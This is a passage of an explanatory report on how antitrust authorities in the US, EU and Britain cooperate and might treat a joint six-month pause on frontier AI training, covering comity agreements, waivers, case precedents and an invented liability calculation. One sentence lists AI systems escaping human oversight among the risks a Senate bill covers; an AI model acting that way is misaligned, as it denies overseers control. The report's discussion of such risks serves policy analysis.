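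So far this is close to the 1991 EU–US agreement, with more countries involved. The 2014 text goes further on evidence by encouraging governments to pass laws, which it calls information gateways, that let authorities exchange confidential material without the company's consent. It also encourages authorities to gather evidence for each other, for example by searching an office or demanding documents on a foreign authority's behalf. An authority usually needs new powers from its legislature to do either, so a government can endorse the recommendation while its officials remain unable to carry out this part.

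### What the surveys found

The OECD and the ICN have twice surveyed authorities about how they cooperate. In July 2012 they sent questions to 120 agencies and received 57 usable responses, according to the OECD's *International Enforcement Co‑operation*. Agencies that cooperated a lot were presumably more willing to answer, so the results may overstate cooperation. Even so, ICN (2018) reported that only a relatively small number of agencies regularly took part in international enforcement, although the number of countries with competition laws had grown very rapidly.

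The second survey, in 2019, is the one in which 86% of authorities said they had never made a positive comity request. Its other results were more encouraging. OECD/ICN found that cooperation had increased since 2012 in every area of enforcement, and that agencies of all sizes gained from it. The report sorts the remaining obstacles into five kinds:

- too little money and too few staff
- difficulty coordinating cases that run on different timetables
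- legal limits, above all on sharing confidential information and gathering evidence for others
- lack of trust, or doubt that the other side would return the favour
- practical problems such as language and time zones

Authorities can do little about time zones, and only legislators can remove most of the legal limits. Timing and trust would probably cause the most trouble in a dispute over a safety agreement. Authorities could not align their investigations if one opened during a six-month pause and another a year later. An authority that had approved the pause might also hesitate to share evidence with one that wanted to punish the pause.

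Follow-up to the 2014 text has been modest. The OECD reviewed progress in *International Co‑operation on Competition Investigations and Proceedings*. In April 2022 its competition committee approved a standard form, described in the OECD's *CEC Template 2022* (2022), on which any competition agency can list the kinds of cooperation it can offer. The form helps officials find out early in a case whether a foreign agency can legally help them, but it does not give that agency any new powers.

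### A network that decides no cases

Authorities from 14 jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and Britain, founded the ICN in 2001, and it now has well over a hundred members. The Commission had wanted binding competition rules at the World Trade Organization. American officials disliked that idea and preferred a forum where agencies could talk without negotiating a treaty. The ICN therefore has no treaty, court or power to make rules, and it also has no headquarters. When it published the 2021 survey with the OECD, the head of the German authority was the ICN's president and Canada's Competition Bureau ran its secretariat.

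Most of the work happens in groups on subjects such as mergers and cartels, where officials draft recommended practices with private lawyers and academics. Members choose which ones to adopt. This has worked fairly well for procedure, because few governments have strong views on matters such as what a merger form should contain. It works less well where countries want different things from competition law. ICN (2022) listed the "ongoing reassessment of competition policy" among the challenges of its third decade, alongside members' limited resources.

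The network also depends on who joins. China had not done so when its Commerce Ministry blocked the P3 shipping alliance in 2014.

The ICN is useful to AI developers mainly because an official in Brussels with doubts about a pause probably already knows whom to call in Washington and London. Developers cannot apply to the network for a ruling, and writing a recommended practice on safety agreements would take longer than a six-month pause.

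### Waivers and why a company might refuse one

Officials can discuss public facts, their timetables and their general theories of a case without anyone's permission. To discuss confidential documents, they usually need a *waiver*, a letter in which the company that supplied the documents allows one named authority to share its information with another. The company often signs through its lawyers. It may be a company under investigation, a cartel member that has confessed, or a customer that gave evidence. The ICN and several authorities publish model forms.

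A typical waiver lets the two authorities exchange the company's documents and data and discuss them freely. The receiving authority must still keep the material confidential. Companies can limit a waiver to certain documents or subjects, and they normally exclude legally privileged material because privilege rules differ between countries. EU law, for example, does not protect advice from in-house lawyers in competition cases, while American law generally does.

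Merging companies usually sign waivers because they cannot complete the deal until the authorities have finished, and they want the remedies to be compatible. Companies accused of an illegal agreement have less reason to sign, since a waiver may give a second authority the evidence it needs for a second fine. They also fear that anything they write for a foreign regulator will end up in an American lawsuit for triple damages, because private plaintiffs there can make very broad demands for documents. Because of this concern, the Commission lets cartel members confess orally.

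AI developers would have a further reason for caution. The file on a safety agreement might contain instructions for making a model help with a cyberattack, and sharing it with more offices would create more places it could leak from.

If a developer refuses a waiver, however, authorities may see different evidence and disagree for that reason alone. Developers who think their safety case is strong should therefore want every authority to read it. A sensible compromise would be to sign a waiver that covers the evaluations but not product plans, though officials may wonder what the company is leaving out.

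Consent is harder to collect when an agreement involves four developers, because British law generally requires it from both the company that supplied the information and the business the information concerns. If Anthropic shared a report with OpenAI, and OpenAI gave it to the CMA, the CMA would normally need permission from both companies if it relied on consent to pass the report on. Developers could settle this in advance by writing a standard waiver into their agreement.

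### Britain after the EU–US agreements

Until the end of 2020 the CMA belonged to the European Competition Network, through which the Commission and national authorities exchange confidential evidence without needing the companies' consent. The Commission could also take over a case from the national authorities. Britain lost both arrangements, so companies can now face a second investigation, as American Airlines and British Airways did over their transatlantic alliance. The 2021 survey report describes regional cooperation as one of the most successful kinds, which makes the loss look more serious.

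The CMA had begun to prepare for this before the transition period ended. In September 2020 it signed a cooperation framework with the Justice Department, the FTC and the competition authorities of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The framework is a non-binding memorandum of understanding. It includes a model agreement that any of the six authorities can use to arrange closer cooperation, including exchanging confidential information and helping with investigations. Unlike the EU, Britain has no general competition treaty with the United States, so if the two countries disagreed about a pause, the OECD recommendation would be one of the few texts calling for them to consult each other.

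Britain's competition arrangements with the EU first consisted only of the competition chapter of the 2020 trade agreement. The chapter requires each side to have an effective competition law, asks their authorities to try to cooperate, and leaves the details to a later agreement. It allows either side to exempt conduct for legitimate public policy reasons if the exemption is transparent and proportionate. British ministers could therefore probably exclude a pause from the Chapter I prohibition without breaching the trade agreement, but the Commission could still apply Article 101 to the pause's effects in the EU.

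Under these terms, cooperation was "largely informal and ad hoc", according to DLA Piper's *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It was still substantial. White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* describes same-day raids on makers of fragrances and construction chemicals, and fines that the two authorities announced on the same date over the recycling of old cars.

The April 2025 car case is as awkward as the diesel cartel for anyone planning a joint standard. Manufacturers had agreed not to pay firms for dismantling old vehicles, and not to advertise how far their cars exceeded minimum recycling requirements. The Commission fined them and their trade association about €458 million, and the CMA imposed fines of about £78 million.

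### The 2026 agreement with the EU

The later agreement took a long time because of quarrels over the trade agreement. Negotiations opened in June 2023 and ended in October 2024, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026). The two sides signed on 25 February 2026. The British government has been free to ratify the agreement since parliamentary scrutiny ended on 10 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Agreement regarding Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026).

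The EU published the text in its Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026). The agreement takes effect only after each side has told the other that it has finished its own procedures, on the first day of the second month after the month of the last notice. A final notice in October would have brought it into force on 1 December.

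The full text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement regarding Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026). Its terms differ from the EU–US agreements in several ways that matter to a safety agreement:

| | EU–US agreements | UK–EU agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC | The Commission, the CMA and all 27 member states' authorities |
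| When notice is due outside merger cases | Early enough for the other side's views to count before formal charges or a decision | Promptly after an authority first publishes an investigative step |
| Negative comity | Six factors to consider | Careful consideration and "all reasonable efforts" at accommodation, with no factors |
| Positive comity | Yes | No article on it |
| Confidential evidence from companies | The Commission needs the supplier's consent to share business secrets | Written consent, unless domestic law allows sharing without it |

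Including the national authorities is an improvement for companies. The German authority, for example, would have to carefully consider important British interests before it acted against a pause, whereas the 1991 agreement requires this only of the Commission. The lack of positive comity is a small loss because authorities have rarely used it.

The agreement uses different wording for notification and negative comity. An authority must notify a case that is likely to affect the important interests of "the other Party", meaning Britain or the EU, but the article on negative comity refers to the important interests of the other *competition authorities*. White & Case point out that the agreement does not define these interests. Protecting the public from dangerous AI is plainly an interest of the British government, but less obviously one of the CMA. A sympathetic official could treat the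 two phrases as equivalent, but another could accept that Britain cares about safety and still say that the comity article does not cover it.

Under the agreement, an authority may use the evidence it receives only to enforce competition law, unless the sender agrees to another use. The CMA would need the Commission's written approval to pass the evidence to the FTC or to another British body, such as the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. Even with approval, it could not give the evidence to an American agency that tests AI models, because the agreement forbids passing shared information to any authority outside the EU and UK that does not enforce competition law. If a CMA investigator found an alarming test result in evidence from the Commission, these rules could keep it from the people best able to understand it. Developers should therefore send such findings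 to safety agencies themselves rather than rely on competition officials to do so.

The agreement also gives executives some protection. It covers Britain's criminal cartel offence, but a receiving authority may use shared evidence to imprison someone only if the sender's own competition law has similar penalties. EU competition law has no such penalties, so the CMA could not use the Commission's evidence to imprison anyone.

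Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement* describes the agreement as mainly a formalisation of existing practice. That seems right, since the agreement requires no change to either side's law, leaves each authority free to withhold information, and excludes the trade agreement's dispute procedure. Either side can end it on 60 days' notice.

### British help for foreign investigations

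Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also expanded the help the CMA can give foreign authorities. If a foreign authority asks, the CMA can use its compulsory powers, such as demanding documents, to gather evidence for an investigation similar to those it carries out itself, even if it has no case of its own. A minister has to authorise the help.

This could matter more to AI developers than positive comity does. The fact that conduct is lawful in Britain is less of an obstacle to a request for evidence, since the CMA would be assisting a foreign case. If the FTC investigated a pause that Britain had excluded from its own competition law, the FTC could still ask the CMA for a London laboratory's files. The developers' safeguard is political, because a minister who had excluded the pause would presumably refuse to authorise help for an authority trying to punish it.

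American agencies would find it hard to reciprocate. A 1994 statute lets them use their powers for a foreign authority, but only under a special mutual assistance agreement, and Australia appears to be the only country that has signed one. The new UK–EU agreement does not change this. British dealings with American authorities still depend on national law and companies' waivers, as DLA Piper (2026) noted.

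### Political quarrels and ordinary casework

From early 2025, American politicians attacked European technology regulation with unusual force. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes and rules burdened American technology companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other people from the United States over what it called censorship. Much of the dispute concerned digital taxes, online speech and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. All three fall outside the ordinary competition rules, and the UK–EU agreement does not cover the Digital Markets Act.

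In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Yet his own Justice Department was challenging the same conduct in court, and five months earlier it had won a ruling that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the same business. The Commission and the Justice Department were both considering whether Google should have to sell some of that business.

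Merger work also continued. In the first half of 2025 the Commission, the CMA and the FTC each approved the chip-design company Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys and required the companies to sell essentially the same businesses. The three authorities are unlikely to have reached such similar terms without their staff talking to each other, though one merger cannot prove that relations were healthy.

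The quarrels probably do more damage to authorities' decisions than to their exchange of information. An official in Brussels who expects tariffs may choose a smaller fine or delay a decision until tensions ease, without outsiders knowing why. Threats also affect companies, because a developer that expects the White House to defend it has less reason to sign a waiver or offer the Commission a compromise. However, after the administration's "moat-digging" remark in October 2026, it was unlikely to threaten Europe for punishing an AI slowdown.

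In Britain the pressure came from the government as well. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. In May they issued a formal statement of priorities, in which they asked the CMA to support economic growth and, in international markets, to consider what other authorities are already doing and avoid duplicating it. This is close to negative comity, but it comes from domestic policy rather than a treaty. It might lead the CMA to leave scrutiny of a worldwide pause to the European Commission. The statement would help developers less if the Commission approved the pause, because the CMA would then have no foreign enforcement to duplicate.

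### AI on the international agenda

Much of the discussion of AI among competition officials has concerned the power of large companies. In 2024 the OECD's competition committee concentrated on access to data, chips and skilled staff. In July of that year the Commission, the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement with similar concerns. They promised to look closely at any claim that making AI systems work with competitors' products would mean sacrificing privacy or security. That warning concerns companies that use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals, but developers who cite safety as a reason to cooperate with rivals should expect similar scrutiny.

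Another part of the OECD deals with AI safety more directly. Since February 2025 it has run a reporting system, developed from G7 talks, in which developers publish how they test their models and manage risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to take part. Each company reports separately, so the system raises little antitrust risk, and it gives rivals some of the information they might otherwise want to exchange privately. The reports don't cover anything as sensitive as a newly discovered way to defeat a model's safeguards, and participants don't commit to slowing development.

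Environmental agreements suggest what to expect if the competition committee took up safety agreements. In 2020 and 2021, officials at the OECD discussed how competition law should treat rivals that cooperate to protect the environment. The CMA followed with its promise on fines in the 2023 green agreements guidance, but the American agencies made no comparable promise.

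## What the cases share, applied to a six-month training pause

When one country has permitted an agreement or merger and another has objected, the objector has usually won in its own market. The table leaves out Amadeus, where both authorities objected to the same conduct, and *Empagran*, where no government had permitted the cartel.

| Case | Who permitted it | Who objected | Did any law require it? | Could the companies leave out the objector's territory? | Who prevailed |
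|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London reinsurers (*Hartford Fire*) | Britain | American states and private plaintiffs | No | Yes | The plaintiffs, on whether they could sue |
| Chinese vitamin C | China | American buyers | Yes, according to the appeals court | Not without breaking Chinese law | The exporters |
| Laker Airways | Nobody, but Britain forbade compliance with the lawsuit | Laker's liquidator | No | No, the flights linked both countries | The liquidator, who obtained a settlement |
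| Wood pulp exporters | United States | European Commission | No | Yes | The Commission, on the American exemption |
| Soda ash exporters | United States | European Commission, later South Africa | No | Yes | Both objectors |
| Gencor and Lonrho | South Africa | European Commission | No | No | The Commission |
| Transatlantic airline alliance | United States | European Commission, later the CMA | No | Yes, route by route | The alliance continued, with concessions |
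| P3 shipping network | United States, and in effect the Commission | China | No | Not in practice | China |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | United States | European Commission | No | No | The merger went ahead after Boeing made promises |
| GE and Honeywell | United States, with conditions | European Commission | No | No | The Commission |
| Microsoft and Activision | European Commission, with conditions | CMA, and the FTC without success | No | Partly, through streaming rights | The CMA, which obtained a different deal |

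Official permission alone was not enough to overcome the objection in any of these cases. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic reasoned that a company permitted to do something is also free not to do it, so it can obey both laws. How much the companies lost depended largely on whether they could give up part of the arrangement and keep the rest. The airlines gave up some slots and kept their alliance, while the shipping lines lost P3 everywhere.

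The Chinese exporters are the main exception, because the appeals court found that Chinese law required them to coordinate. President Reagan's decision to close the criminal investigation into transatlantic fares is another, though it did not stop Laker's private lawsuit. A trial court in Washington State has also dismissed most of the claims against two hockey leagues on comity grounds, but the players have appealed.

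The table probably makes comity look weaker than it is, because a case that an official quietly closes after reading a foreign government's letter is never litigated and leaves little trace. On the other hand, four of the eleven cases are mergers, which authorities treat more leniently than a pause, and China reviewed P3 under its merger law.

### If the United States exempts the pause and the EU condemns it

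In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption that would fit the test agreement fairly well. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. The listed risks include helping to build biological or cyber weapons and escaping human oversight. Before starting a joint pause, companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but would not need its approval.

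This is weaker than the antitrust immunity that airlines receive before they act on an agreement, since a developer relying on this bill might not find out until trial whether it is protected. The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. Plaintiffs would reply that developers who skip six months of large training runs also save a lot of money on computing. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop even a sincere pause by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer catch up.

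Suppose the bill passes, the developers satisfy all its terms, and the Commission still decides that their pause broke Article 101. They could have obeyed both laws by not pausing together, so any argument about conflicting obligations would fail under *Wood Pulp*. In the EU courts, they would have to show either that the Commission had misjudged the pause or that the pause met the four conditions for an exception.

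The American exemption would give the developers little evidence for this. They would write the notice themselves, and nobody in the US government would have to find that the danger was real. The bill also lets the Justice Department use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to seek one, so the Department probably could not pass it to the European Commission. The developers would have to send it themselves, ideally with an independent assessment.

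Under the 1991 agreement, the Commission would have to notify the US government and consider US interests. A US statute passed before the pause would be good evidence of those interests. The Commission could still take action, but only under EU law, because a positive comity request to the US would fail.

American subscribers would lose their federal claims, and probably most state ones, because the bill uses a definition of antitrust law that includes state statutes consistent with federal law. European customers could sue in their national courts, which are not allowed to contradict a Commission decision that the pause was illegal.

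The developers would probably complete the six-month pause and learn its legal consequences much later, because Commission investigations usually take years. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but it had not done so for 18 years when it acted against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

### If the EU supports the pause and the United States condemns it

This was closer to the actual situation in late 2026. Von der Leyen had offered to convene the labs, while the Trump administration had dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging". Suppose the Commission goes beyond that offer and either issues favourable informal guidance or formally declares that Article 101 does not apply to the pause.

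The developers could again obey both laws by not pausing together, so under *Hartford Fire* there is no true conflict. The Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane* factors would be little help to American developers with American subscribers.

Plaintiffs would find a pause agreement easier to prove than the one alleged in *Buist*, which the subscribers have to piece together from an essay and some replies. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for quitting make a pause credible, but also establish the existence and terms of an agreement between competitors.

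The developers' best argument would be that frontier AI differs from the engineering contracts in *Professional Engineers*. Felstead sees some merit in this, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test. The test agreement would not benefit much, since its pause begins for everyone at once, whether or not any model has failed. Developers could improve their odds by letting training continue until the evaluators find a specific danger.

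Under the 1991 agreement, the Justice Department and the FTC would have to consider European interests before acting, and they might decide not to challenge the pause. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would have no such duty. American subscribers could sue for triple damages and an injunction, and a single judge in California could end the pause worldwide by granting the injunction.

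*Empagran* would prevent European customers from recovering their own losses in the United States. Their claims at home would fail if the pause met the four conditions. An informal guidance letter from the Commission supporting the pause would not bind the national judges hearing those claims, but a formal declaration would be very hard for them to ignore.

### If Britain approves and the other two have not decided

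Suppose British ministers exclude the pause from the Chapter I prohibition, and neither the US nor the EU has taken a position. The developers are then protected only in the UK, the smallest of their three markets, even though this looks like the mildest of the three situations because nobody disagrees yet.

The companies can obey every law by waiting to start the pause. If they start it, courts may act before the authorities do. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, and a national court in the EU can apply Article 101 without a Commission decision. An American judge would give the British exclusion no more weight than the Supreme Court gave British approval of the reinsurers.

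Consultation could achieve more here than in the other two situations, because neither Washington nor Brussels has a position to defend, but the cooperation agreements are mainly designed for enforcement. The new UK–EU agreement requires the CMA to notify Brussels after it first publishes an investigative step. Approving a pause is not an investigation, so this duty would not apply. With the United States, Britain has only the non-binding OECD recommendation and a memorandum of understanding. British officials would have to volunteer their reasons, and the developers would have to sign waivers so that the CMA could share their evidence.

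British customers would lose their claims under the Chapter I prohibition, unless the approval were only an encouraging meeting with the CMA. American and EU customers would keep their own claims in either case.

The developers would therefore do best to make the whole agreement conditional on favourable answers from the other two authorities, as merging companies do. The main objection is that a pause requiring every authority's approval may begin too late. United and bmi waited more than five years for governments to meet the condition on their alliance.

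### A government order to pause

Antitrust law has little bearing on a company that acts alone to obey its government. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers worldwide lost access to the models for more than two weeks, but they had no claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act or Article 101 because Anthropic had made no agreement with a competitor.

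A government could stop training in the same way. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Suppose the four developers are American, and the US government separately orders each of them not to start a training run above a set size for six months. The result would be almost the same as under the test agreement, but none of the three regimes would have an agreement to condemn. The Commission might complain to the US government that European customers still had to wait longer for better models, but it would have no case against the developers under Article 101. One government with authority over all four companies could therefore remove the competition problem in all three jurisdictions without asking the other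 two governments. Britain or the EU could not do this nearly as well, because most of the training would take place outside their territory.

The developers would still have to be careful about how they complied with the orders. If they met to settle what counted as a training run, or chose a common restart date that the orders left open, they would be making an agreement of their own. They should take such questions to the regulator, which can send everyone the same answer.

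The June order also shows the risk of doing more than an order requires. The Commerce Department had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic was free to do so on its own. If four developers had received similar orders and agreed among themselves to cut off everyone, American customers could have argued that the agreement went beyond the orders. The developers would have answered that they had no other practical way to comply, and a court would have had to decide.

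Joint action is necessary less often than it seems. Government inspectors could verify a pause by visiting each lab separately, although the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, argues in an essay that Felstead discusses that each lab would have to verify that the others had stopped training. Developers could also report dangerous capabilities to a public body, which would warn other developers. The most convincing case for joint action is probably an emergency, such as a flaw in several companies' models that their engineers can fix only by working together.

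If a government ordered competing developers to work together, they might face a true conflict. If the order came from Britain or the EU, an American court could dismiss a case against them, as the Second Circuit did for the Chinese exporters. An American order would give them less certainty in Europe, where neither the EU courts nor the British statute clearly recognises foreign compulsion as a defence.

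Governments often prefer pressure to orders. A minister might tell the developers to agree on a limit by March or face legislation in April. The developers would feel they had no choice, but legally they could refuse and wait for the legislation. An American court would probably treat the threat as encouragement, and government encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. Developers in this position should ask the minister for an order instead.

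They should also ask for it in writing, because companies acting together would rely on the exact wording as their defence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the US government had not published the June order, and outsiders knew it mainly from Anthropic's description of an "export controls directive" based on national security powers. That did not matter much for one company acting alone.

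### What the pause could cost one developer

The following figures are invented. One of the four developers has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion. Customers pay the four developers a total of $60 billion a year in the United States, $32 billion in the EU and $12 billion in Britain, and this developer receives a quarter of each amount. Suppose customers spend six months, because of the pause, using models worth 5% less to them than the ones they would otherwise have had.

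American customers then lose $60 billion × ½ × 5%, or $1.5 billion, which a court would treble to $4.5 billion. By the same method, EU customers lose $0.8 billion and British customers $0.3 billion. The Commission and the CMA can each fine the developer up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or $4 billion. The table shows the developer's maximum exposure in the three situations, the first two of which exclude Britain.

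| Liability ($ billion) | US exempts, EU condemns | EU supports, US condemns | Only Britain approves, and the others later condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Damages to EU customers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Triple damages to American customers | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 4.8 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The situation that looks mildest is the most expensive, because British approval removes only the smallest liability, a fine of up to $4 billion and damages of $0.3 billion. If all three regimes condemned the pause, the developer's maximum exposure would be $13.6 billion, about a third of its annual turnover.

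The American figure is the whole group's liability. This developer made a quarter of the sales, so its proportionate share would be about $1.1 billion, but the plaintiffs could collect all $4.5 billion from it, and it could not make the others contribute. If the other three settled early for $200 million each, the court would subtract $600 million from the trebled total, leaving the last developer facing $3.9 billion. The risk of being last gives even a developer with a good defence a strong reason to settle. In Europe, a company that pays more than its share can generally recover the excess from the others.

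Fines are usually well below the maximum. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission starts with a percentage of the company's relevant sales in Europe and multiplies it by the length of the infringement in years. For cartels, it adds a further percentage of one year's sales, however short the infringement was. If both percentages were 20%, this developer would owe $2.4 billion: $0.8 billion for the six months and $1.6 billion for taking part. A shorter pause may be easier to justify, but if the justification failed, the fine for a three-month pause would still be $2 billion.

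The Commission reduced the fines in the diesel case by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Developers could not count on the same reduction, since the diesel case is now the precedent.

The 5% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because each side's experts would be arguing about models that nobody had trained. Doubling it would double the damages without changing the maximum fines. The calculation also doesn't credit the developers for any disaster that the pause prevented, and an American court probably wouldn't either.

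### Ways to reduce the conflict

A narrower agreement is the simplest remedy. If the developers dropped the limit on training and kept the exchange of findings about dangerous capabilities, all three regimes would probably accept the agreement, but the developers would lose the extra time that the pause was meant to provide. Even narrow cooperation makes company lawyers nervous. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped to develop the proposal behind the Senate bill, cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Meserole said that members had been cautious about discussing even how to detect distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers, and had not discussed how to counter it.

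Developers who still want a pause could each make a separate public commitment and let outside evaluators check it. The legal risk in the US, EU and UK would be much lower because the developers would have no agreement with each other, but any of them could change its mind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every lab in an open letter to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused.

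The legal risk of such a commitment depends heavily on its wording. "We will stop if our model fails this test" depends on the developer's own model, whereas "We will stop if our three main rivals stop" invites those rivals to accept, and a plaintiff could call their acceptance an agreement. The Anthropic Institute's essay comes close to the second kind, because it says Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The first kind is legally safer but less realistic commercially, since a company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to another developer.

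Parallel requests for guidance would suit developers who want to keep a joint agreement and can wait. The developers would ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, the Commission for informal guidance and the CMA for its view at the same time, with waivers that let the three authorities compare evidence. Asking them one after another could easily take more than a year. Even parallel requests would probably take about seven months, judging by the Commission's first two letters, and the developers would have to reveal a lot about unreleased models. They would also risk a written refusal from one authority after describing their plan in detail.

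Territorial limits work for some agreements about release. If the Commission objected to a joint delay in releasing a model, the developers could exclude Europe from the agreement and each decide for itself when to sell there. They already choose where to offer their products, and a customer's location is easier to check than nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June. But the delay would then do less for safety. Someone who gets a model in Europe can use it against targets anywhere, and Just Security points out that access to any one of several comparable models may be enough for a foreign lab to copy their abilities.

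A limit on training can hardly be confined to one territory. If the developers stopped training large models in American data centres but carried on in Norway, this would achieve nothing for safety, because a finished model can be copied to any country in a few hours. They also could not exempt European customers from the pause, because there would be no newly trained model to offer them. A regulator that objects to the effect of a training pause in its own market is therefore objecting to the whole pause.

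Unlike guidance, legislation could protect a joint pause from private plaintiffs. Congress could pass the Senate bill, the EU could adopt an exemption for defined safety agreements, and British ministers could use their existing power. The three exemptions would have to match, because developers would be protected in all three jurisdictions only for conduct that every exemption covered. The American exemption for sharing information about cyber threats suggests how long this could take. The agencies issued guidance in April 2014, and Congress turned it into an exemption 20 months later, without a major dispute over whether companies should slow down.

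An AI exemption would be harder to pass. Gold reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but by October the administration was openly hostile to a broad one. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Several members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also do not trust Congress to handle the subject, partly because new technology could soon make a detailed exemption obsolete. One would rather regulate AI development directly, arguing that the major developers have shown they cannot manage the risks themselves.

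Another advantage of direct regulation for a training pause is that one government with authority over the developers can impose it, whereas developers who agreed to pause among themselves would need an exemption in every important market. But that government has to choose the limit itself, defend it to voters and competitors, and decide when to lift it.
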